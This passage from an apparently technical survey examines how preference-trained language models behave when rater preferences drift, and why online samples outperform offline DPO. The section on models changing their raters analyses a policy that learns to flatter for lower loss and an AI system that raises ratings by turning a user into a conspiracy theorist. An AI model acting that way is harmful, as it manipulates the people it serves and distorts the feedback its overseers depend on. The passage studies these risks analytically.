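The theory of dueling bandits covers this case for comparisons. In each round the learner picks two of K options and sees only which one wins, so N now counts single comparisons. Its loss is the average margin above 50 percent by which the currently best option would beat the two it picked. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that a learner that knows V can keep its total dynamic regret to the order of

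$$V^{1/3}K^{1/3}N^{2/3}$$

up to logarithms, and that no learner can do better in general. The argument divides the comparisons into blocks of length Δ. Within a block, competing with a fixed option costs about √(KΔ), which adds up to N√(K/Δ) over all the blocks. Drift inside the blocks adds about VΔ. Short blocks waste comparisons on relearning and long ones rely on outdated preferences, and the best length balances the two costs.

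With two options, V = 0.6 and constants left out, the bound on average regret is 0.39 after 20 comparisons, which is useless because choosing the wrong option every time would give an average regret of only 0.3. The bound falls to 0.1 after 1,200 comparisons. If preferences never stop changing, it never reaches zero. For example, a steady drift of ten percentage points per thousand comparisons keeps it at about 0.06.

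Knowing V in advance is unrealistic, and V also counts changes that do not matter. If raters keep changing their minds about which of two bad responses is worse, V grows although the best response stays the same. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm needs no advance knowledge, and its regret depends only on how often the best option changes. It assumes that, at any given time, one option beats all the others.

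A learner that ranks responses by their average win rate, as a Bradley-Terry fit does when all pairs are equally common, faces a harder problem. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) gives a lower bound on regret that grows as V^(1/4)·N^(3/4). At that rate, halving the average regret with V fixed takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 8.

### Forgetting old labels

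A developer can track changing preferences by giving old labels less weight. A sliding window drops them after a set number of rounds. Discounting multiplies a label's weight by a factor ω, slightly below 1, for every round that passes. The table applies these rules to the example, assuming enough labels per round that sampling error is negligible. The last column shows how many rounds' worth of labels each rule effectively uses after a long period without change.

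| Rule | Rounds before the switch to B | Win rate over 20 rounds | Effective rounds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10, and then only a tie | 50% | All |
| Last five rounds only | 3 | 71% | 5 |
| Discounting, ω = 0.9 | 5 | 65% | 19 |
| Discounting, ω = 0.8 | 3 | 71% | 9 |

The last column shows the downside of adapting. Suppose raters always prefer A to B 55 percent of the time, and each round has 20 comparisons. A five-round window contains 100 labels, and B will be ahead in about 16 percent of these windows, however long training lasts. If all rounds are weighted equally, the chance of that error is about 2 percent after 20 rounds and keeps falling.

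Forgetting also removes the stability behind the regret bound for follow-the-leader, which relied on each new round moving the average less than the one before. In the guessing game with squared error, a learner that guesses the average of the last five fair coin flips loses about 0.30 per round, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed guess, and this regret of 0.05 per round doesn't shrink as the game goes on.

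*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) introduces NS-DPO, a version of DPO that discounts older comparisons by multiplying each pair's term in the loss by ω raised to the pair's age. For policies with a linear score, the paper bounds the shortfall in reward under the latest preferences. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are stationary. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than 4 times as many. The best ω falls as the variation budget grows, so a developer has to guess how much preferences will change to choose ω.

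The main NS-DPO experiments trained Llama-2-7B-chat on UltraFeedback pairs spread over 100 time steps. One reward model, PairRM, labeled the early pairs, and another, ArmoRM, labeled the later ones and the test set. If the change comes at step 81, only 20 percent of the training labels come from ArmoRM, but with a discount factor of ω = 0.95 they carry 65 percent of the weight. When the two reward models disagreed on more than 70 percent of pairs and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When they disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Discounting did no visible harm when preferences stayed the same, probably because the 10,000 pairs still left plenty of data.

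Son and colleagues also simulated gradual change by moving from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend barely helped.

These tests favor discounting because the simulated changes were large and permanent, and because in one set of experiments the researchers chose ω using the date of the change, which a developer often would not know. The data were also fixed, so the tests do not show how discounting interacts with fresh responses. On-policy training gives developers a specific reason to keep old comparisons, which may be the only ones that include responses the policy no longer writes.

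More recent work on discounting is mostly theoretical. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a family of models that includes logistic models. Its algorithm combines discounting with small updates, so the computation needed in each round no longer grows with the number of past rounds.

### Why the labeling rule changes

Whether to discount old labels depends on why the new ones differ. The simplest case is a revised labeling instruction, because the developer knows when it changed. In an experiment by Son and colleagues that resembles such a revision, the labels on a set of safety prompts switch from following a helpfulness score to following a safety score, and the advantage of discounting is greater the more recent the switch is. A developer who knows when the instruction changed could instead relabel the old pairs or include the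 instruction in the reward model's input.

Rater turnover can change the labels even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example with three groups of raters, A beats B 60 percent of the time because 60 percent of raters rank A first. If hiring reduces that group to 45 percent, B wins most comparisons. Discounting older labels would then adapt the model to the latest hires, which is useful only if they represent the intended users better than their predecessors.

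Fatigue and practice affect how the same person labels over time, though the evidence comes mostly from labeling single texts. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites research showing that crowdworkers' performance declines with session length and repetition. It also cites a visible but unexplained fall in agreement across batches of sentiment labels in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence and later relabeled the same items. They became faster, but agreement between experts (Krippendorff's α) rose only from 0.383 to 0.405, and agreement between non-experts stayed at about 0.29.

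A rater's general strictness can also shift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked the passages they found annoying in research papers. One marked 5.6 percent of passages from recent papers in the first batch and 10.0 percent in a second batch labeled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. Comparisons offer some protection against these shifts, because a rater who becomes equally stricter about both responses still makes the same choice.

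No-regret guarantees offer less protection when raters discover new criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's outputs, and reports a problem it calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria, some of which seem to depend on the particular outputs they have seen. For example, a rater who comes across an invented reference may start checking references in every response. This matters more with on-policy data, because each new policy exposes raters to new kinds of responses and so influences the standard they apply next.

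A change in raters' preferences between rounds may be an improvement, in which case the later labels deserve more weight. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people may judge advice differently after acting on it than when they first read it. An immediate label can therefore be misleading even if the rater's values never change.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate real change from random error in people's comparisons. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

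Random error alone could explain that. But models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests some drift, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). A Bradley-Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. In three of four tests on the unstable group, a model trained on one session also predicted choices less accurately the later they were made.

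Other participants simplified their decisions, relying more on the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier choices, or may have been forming a considered view, in which case the later choices are better. A developer cannot tell which from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting for real changes and noise-tolerant training for random ones, and suggest asking people for their reasons. Participants compared kidney patients over a period of days, so the study shows that comparisons can drift but not how much raters' comparisons of text responses drift over months.

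A developer can at least detect drift by including the same pairs in every round, as Stiennon and colleagues did with one kind of comparison. Because the responses are identical, a change in the results must come from the raters or their instructions. The developer needs about 350 independent labels on these pairs in each of two rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent in how often raters prefer a given response, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

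### When the model changes its raters

In the A and B example, preferences would have changed whatever the policy did. If the model's responses alter what raters want, ordinary regret has a more serious flaw, because it scores alternative choices on the actual sequence of losses, even though those choices could have changed the losses.

Suppose a policy can write plain or flattering answers, and raters who have just read flattering answers become harder to please.

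| Previous round | Loss for plain answers | Loss for flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Flattering answers have the lower loss in both rows, so a policy that always flatters has no regret. It loses 0.5 per round, while plain answers would have lost 0.6 under the losses that occurred. But a policy that gave plain answers from the start would have lost only 0.2 per round.

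Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret for such cases. It lets each loss depend on the whole history of choices, and compares the learner with what would have happened if it had made another choice all along:

$$\mathrm{PolicyRegret}_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\min_x\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(x,\dots,x)$$

The flattering policy has a policy regret of about 30 over 100 rounds. Dynamic regret would miss the problem too, because flattering answers are the best choice in every round given the earlier rounds.

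No learner can guarantee low policy regret if early choices may have permanent effects. In Arora and colleagues' proof, every later loss is 1 if the learner opens with a certain choice and 0 otherwise, whatever it does afterwards. The learner has no information about which choice this is when it opens. Its ordinary regret is zero even if it opens badly, because all the choices in each later round have the same loss.

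If the effects fade after a limited number of rounds, the learner can keep each choice for a batch of rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. In the example, ten plain rounds average a loss of at most 0.24 and ten flattering rounds average at least 0.46, so the learner can tell that the plain policy is better. Arora and colleagues show that batching gives an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √N a policy regret of order N^(2/3). For preference training, this is a reason to keep showing a policy's responses to the same raters for a while before evaluating the policy, which conflicts with refreshing the responses as often as possible.

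### Stable models and models that exert influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect what they predict, as when a bank charges a borrower judged risky a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if refitting leaves it unchanged, like the stable reward models described earlier, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss once its own influence is counted.

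The two can differ, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows. Suppose people choose option A 70 percent of the time, and a published forecast shifts this rate up or down by a quarter of the forecast's distance above or below 50 percent. A forecast of 70 percent raises the actual rate to 75 percent, refitting to 75 raises it to about 76, and the process settles at about 77, where forecast and behavior agree. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 90 percent. It raises the actual rate to 80 percent, and the more lopsided choice is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the 10-point overestimate adds.

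Repeated refitting therefore adapts to people's reactions without optimizing for them. Minimizing a loss that includes the model's influence on people, however, rewards making them more predictable. Preference training in rounds resembles repeated refitting. Each update fits labels that raters have already given, so it does not optimize for changing the raters. It may still change them by accident, and later updates will then fit their changed preferences.

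Refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. Otherwise it may never settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so the refitted forecast alternates between 1 and 0. Raters who tire of whichever style is common could produce a similar cycle. Wolf and colleagues apply the same framework to repeated training of reward models, but in their setting the responses shift while the labeling rule stays fixed.

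*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) doesn't require a weak response, because it allows a random mixture of models. In the alternating example, a mixture of the forecast ½ and one just below it is almost stable, because the outcomes average ½ and no single forecast would fit them noticeably better. The method also needs exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier one, which would matter to a developer who has to pay raters after each deployment.

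Stability does not settle whether the influence was acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy material at −100, but once he believes it, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes his ratings as he gives them will influence him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that always maximizes his initial ratings leaves him alone, but if he already believes the material at the start, it keeps him believing it.

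Labels collected once, before training, more closely reflect raters' initial preferences, while labels collected in rounds more closely reflect their current ones. Collecting new labels can therefore correct an outdated standard, but it can also reinforce a change in preferences that the model caused. The model's incentive to change preferences is strongest when training rewards it for ratings over a long interaction with the same person, and weaker when training rewards single responses. Paid raters may also react differently from users who rely on a model every day.

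Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. Mathematics alone can't determine which preferences should count, because the same numbers could also describe influence the person would later be right to welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern from one person to a population, whose values may also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

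### Change that the learner can predict

Change that the learner causes has one advantage over change from outside, because it stops when the learner's choices stop changing. Cheng and colleagues build on this in a setting they call continuous online learning, where the loss function depends only on the learner's current choice and similar choices lead to similar loss functions. DAgger was their main motivation, since the states in each round depend on the policy used to collect them.

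Dynamic regret here depends on θ from the earlier analysis of DAgger's last policy, which is small when the loss changes slowly with the learner's choice. If θ is below 1, a learner that just minimizes the latest loss keeps its total dynamic regret below a constant, however many rounds follow. For example, suppose the loss is the squared distance from a target that moves half as far as the learner does. A learner that starts one unit from the point where the two meet halves its distance to that point every round. Its dynamic regret is 0.25, then 0.063, then 0.016, and the total never exceeds one third. The learner needs neither a variation budget nor old data. With noisy feedback, the average dynamic regret of a method that takes small steps still tends to zero.

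If θ is above 1, Cheng and colleagues know of no efficient general method, and they prove that such a method would also solve a class of equilibrium problems widely believed to be hard. They also allow some outside drift. If θ is below 1 and each round's loss is known exactly, average dynamic regret still goes to zero as long as the total outside drift grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

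Human raters fit this model only in part. It assumes that the same policy always faces the same loss, as do Perdomo and colleagues. But raters who learned in round two to check references will still check them in round nine, even if the developer brings back the round-one policy. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work the case where losses depend on the learner's whole history.

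## Explanations that do not depend on regret

A reward model trained once doesn't change between rounds, but its labels on fresh responses add nothing to what the developer knows about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why such labels improve results anyway. Sampling isn't strictly necessary, because one could in principle calculate the best policy for a given reward model by working backward from complete responses to single tokens. They also doubt that DAgger's argument applies, since a model that can only append tokens cannot undo a mistake.

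### Two routes to the same policy

Their theorems sharpen the puzzle. Suppose that β = 1, that an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty (equivalent to using a uniform reference policy), and that the reward model class contains exactly the functions log π(y | x) for policies π in the policy class.

A developer can now fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons and optimize a policy against it, or fit a policy π̂ directly by using log π as the score. Both fits minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so r̂ = log π̂. The best policy for r̂ is then

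$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

because the probabilities in the denominator add up to one. The detour through a reward model ends at the policy that direct fitting would have found.

This holds for any dataset, however small or badly chosen, so poor coverage cannot make the two methods' results differ when the theorem's conditions hold. Those conditions are exact optimization, a unique best fit and matching classes. With a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the best DPO solution among all possible policies. If fresh samples help in practice, at least one of these conditions must fail.

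### Tests with one optimizer

Swamy and colleagues looked for the failing condition in a summarization task, using about 93,000 human comparisons and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with an extra layer to produce a score, and was trained on the same comparisons. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The researchers trained both the online and offline policies with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates.

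With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the comparisons was used. A policy that had already finished offline DPO improved further when it trained on its own summaries, and a second pass over the fixed pairs did not help as much. Online training also scored better on the objective both methods are meant to optimize, so the gain was not just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

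The online runs sampled only one batch, from the policy as it stood at the start. A bound on average regret over many rounds has nothing to say about a gain that appears after one. (Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries also gives a stronger contrast than most fixed pairs offer, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of freshness.)

They then tested several possible explanations.

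| Possible reason for the gain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Use the same DPO penalty in both runs | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to compute | Add prompts until the online dataset is nearly three times as large | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all fixed pairs from the starting policy, with GPT-4o's labels | Online training still improved a policy that had finished offline DPO |
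| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Compare a separate reward model with the scores implied by a policy | The separate model was better, but on familiar responses too |

The test with more prompts was based on the idea that redundant information can save work, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the solution. If that applied here, tripling the data should have helped, but it hardly did.

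The test with narrow data supports the coverage explanation more than Swamy and colleagues suggest. When the fixed pairs came from the starting policy, online training from that same policy only matched offline DPO. Using the reward model improved results only after the policy had changed and generated new summaries. The test did not include a run with a second pass over the fixed pairs, so additional training may explain part of that improvement.

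### Judging as the simpler task

They favor the explanation that judging is often simpler than generating. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but choosing the path requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model has to learn only the rule for good paths, while DPO has to learn the turns directly from comparisons.

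The equivalence theorem gives both methods equally large classes to search, but in practice the two-stage method can search a smaller set of policies. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when their class also contains complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will probably be simple too. The second stage then considers only policies that are best under some simple reward, while direct fitting searches the whole class. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the second stage is exact, it finds the policy in that smaller set that best fits the comparisons. Turning a reward into a policy is also harder than the reverse. A policy's implied reward is a sum of log-probabilities, but computing token probabilities from a score for whole responses requires accounting for every possible continuation.

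In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of the policy's own size, and a much larger one did no better. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. Reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge scored 84.20, while fine-tuning on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model scored 81.93. The two methods also train on text written by different models, so the judge's easier task may not fully explain the difference.

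If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which need little planning, and GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point. The second experiment rewarded summaries for sharing words, in order, with a hidden human-written summary. A perfect judge would need to store that summary, and anyone who had it could copy it. Online training did not help, while a second pass over the fixed pairs helped slightly.

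Both results fit other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so the fixed pairs may already have covered the good ones. In the word-overlap task, nobody can work out a person's exact wording from the post alone, and the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues' explanation also implies that the gap closes with unlimited data. The gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew, which they attribute to having far too few comparisons to pin down the policy. They may be right, but then this result doesn't test their explanation.

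### Objections to the judging explanation

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that a policy must learn to generate good responses in order to rank them. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so a correct answer can rank above every wrong one and still be extremely rare. The paper proves that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the starting model gives a correct answer once in a billion tries, the trained one may do so only once in 45,000.

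They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find. A policy trained on comparisons ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, and a separate reward model ranked 98.0 percent correctly, but the policy never produced a correct route. Learning to judge was therefore no harder for the policy than for the reward model, but it did not improve the policy's answers. Fresh samples from the policy would not have helped either, since none would have contained a correct route for a labeler to prefer.

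Razin and colleagues find a different explanation: implicit reward models usually do worse than separate ones because they depend more on exact wording. After training on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2 percent of the time. Raising the probability of one wording had lowered the probability of others with the same meaning. But on new subjects such as mathematics or code, implicit reward models did about as well as separate ones or better.

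Razin and colleagues prove that, if the network's internal features stay fixed, an implicit reward model trained on one-token responses ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, while a separate reward model can rank them correctly. This also weakens the reasoning behind the two-word experiment, which is Swamy and colleagues' argument that learning the reward and learning the policy should be equally hard when the response is one token.

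Shi and colleagues make the judging explanation more precise. In a task with two-token responses, the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but DPO also has to represent how the second token is likely to turn out, which can involve all d. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can fall to the order of (k ln d)/n, while DPO's error is of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the second rate is about 14 times the first. In their experiments with a small GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models were more accurate than DPO, especially with less data.

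However, the advantage in the theorem depends on how the reward model is fitted. The better rate comes from searching over small sets of features, which takes a lot of computation. For a computationally efficient method, the bound is √((k ln d)/n), which here is larger than d/n once n exceeds about 14,500. The proof that DPO cannot beat d/n applies only once n is at least on the order of d², which is a million in this example.

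Two recent experiments suggest that an easy check is not sufficient. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose failed training runs, with a program grading the answers. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, a short run of reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on familiar tasks, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every sample, so the program had few better answers to reward. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a second language model supplied the reward for a small Qwen model. The trained model beat its starting version 70.0 percent of the time with the best judges and 55.8 percent with a judge whose weights were random. A small part of such gains may therefore have nothing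 to do with judgment, and the rest depends on how capable the judge is. (These judges had not learned from comparisons on the task, which may be why size mattered more than it did for Swamy and colleagues.)

### Keeping the KL penalty in force

An earlier explanation concerns the penalty instead of the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is an average over the current policy's responses, so measuring it requires fresh samples. DPO's loss contains the penalty only implicitly, through the responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this implicit penalty can fail.

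Suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. A and B are equally good, and β = 0.1. A DPO policy that scores both A and B too low by 0.1 still has the right difference between them, so its loss is as low as possible. But its probabilities for A and B are each multiplied by exp(−1), or 0.37, and the remaining 63 percent of the probability goes to C. No comparison has included C, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. If the developer sampled from this policy, they would see C almost immediately.

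Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data that cover the responses of every candidate policy. For two-stage training, the data need to cover only policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, because a reward model with scores between −R and R can't move the policy further than that.

Their method, HyPO, tests the explanation directly. It applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and uses unlabeled responses sampled from the current policy to measure and reduce the KL divergence. The table gives results for summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge.

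| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The result for the larger model is stronger evidence, because the smaller model's gain in win rate is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 30.7, compared with 28.4 for DPO. HyPO's fresh samples have no labels, so they add no information about preferences and no terms to the regret on labels, and neither can explain these gains. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which suggests that enforcing the penalty is only part of the benefit of fresh samples.

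Swamy and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that their online and offline runs used the same penalty. But DPO's penalty acts only on the responses in the training pairs. In online training the policy writes those responses, so the same formula can have a different effect.

### The same data in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an experiment close to the coverage test proposed earlier, in which a new copy of the initial model trains on a better policy's saved responses. They used 770-million-parameter models, four public preference datasets and the IPO loss, which is related to DPO, with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of people. At the same KL divergence from the initial model, the models trained online generally won more comparisons than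 those trained offline, even though the researchers tuned the settings only for offline training.

They saved every labeled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them, so coverage was identical to the online run's. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the ordinary fixed data, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

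This result is a problem for the regret explanation as well as the coverage explanation. Follow-the-leader refits to the whole pool of data, and an exact fit doesn't depend on the order of the data. If the advantage came from the pool's contents, shuffling the data should have preserved most of the advantage.

Pairs written entirely by the final online policy were even less useful. A new policy trained on them improved only slightly on the starting model, although the responses in the pairs were far better than its own. These pairs compare good responses with each other, so they contain no evidence that either response is better than what the starting model writes. The earlier example had the same weakness once the trained policy had stopped writing response A. Pairs in which the starting model wrote at least one response worked better.

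In contrast, the controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues found that responses from improved models helped even in a fixed dataset. But they used that dataset to train a reward model, which then scored fresh samples during reinforcement learning. Good coverage may be enough for a reward model but not for a policy fitted directly to the same pairs.

The choice of loss also matters. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on the better response of each pair, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. This result fits Song and colleagues' explanation, because a loss that only raises the probability of observed responses can't leave probability on unseen ones as DPO did with response C. Tang and colleagues also found that offline IPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than online IPO did, which fits the same explanation.

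Better classification did not explain the gap between online and offline training. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the fixed pairs correctly and the online policies about half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Online training kept its lead with models of up to 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, however, training on the shuffled data came closer to matching it as the models grew, so coverage may explain more of the gap in large models. *Aletheia* (2026) also found that the gap narrows with size in models that judge computer code. GRPO on fresh samples beat DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion, though the two methods differ in their losses as well as their data.

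### Pushing down bad responses

Whether fresh samples help may also depend on how often the reference policy already produces good responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained models with artificial rewards based on length. More frequent sampling led to faster and better learning when the reward favored the shortest responses, which the reference policy rarely produced, but made almost no difference when the reward favored the average length in the dataset.

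Training that lowers the probability of bad responses showed the same pattern. Offline DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the target was short responses, but the two methods performed about the same when the target was responses of average length. Combining DPO with fresh samples worked best for short responses.

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the best policy produces A and B half the time each. A policy that produces only A has a reverse divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, because reverse divergence averages over the policy's own responses. Its forward divergence is infinite, because forward divergence averages over the best policy's responses, including B. Fine-tuning on good responses reduces the forward divergence and has to spread probability over all of them. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples reduces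 the reverse divergence, so it can quickly concentrate probability on a few. The drawback is less variety, which Lanchantin and colleagues observed in their mathematics runs.

### Predictions that differ

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about when fresh responses help.

| Explanation | With a fixed judge | With fresh human labels | When answers are easy to check |
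|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Gains accumulate over many rounds | Refitting corrects errors on the policy's own responses | No special effect |
| Coverage | Most of the gain comes early and survives shuffling | Labels are worth more on responses near the target | Little gain if the model already writes correct answers often |
| Enforcing the KL penalty | Samples help even without labels | Unlabeled samples bring the same benefit | Little gain, since an exact checker never overrates unfamiliar answers |
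| Faster movement toward a few good responses | Gains only if the judge prefers responses that are rare at first | The same as with a judge | Gains depend on how rare correct answers are |
| Judging is simpler than generating | Large gains without new labels | Labels on old responses work nearly as well | The largest gains, if answers are also hard to write |
| Sensitivity to wording | A separate reward model's labels help DPO | Fresh labels help DPO more than a separate reward model | No special effect |

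The column for human labels is the least tested. A developer could test it with two runs on the same prompts. In one, raters would label the current policy's responses, and in the other, a reward model trained on earlier labels would score the responses. If simpler judging is the main reason for the gains, the two runs should perform similarly for a long time. If correcting errors matters more, the run with raters should pull ahead as the policy moves away from the old data. Stiennon and colleagues' frozen reward model failed under heavy optimization, which suggests that the run with raters would eventually pull ahead.
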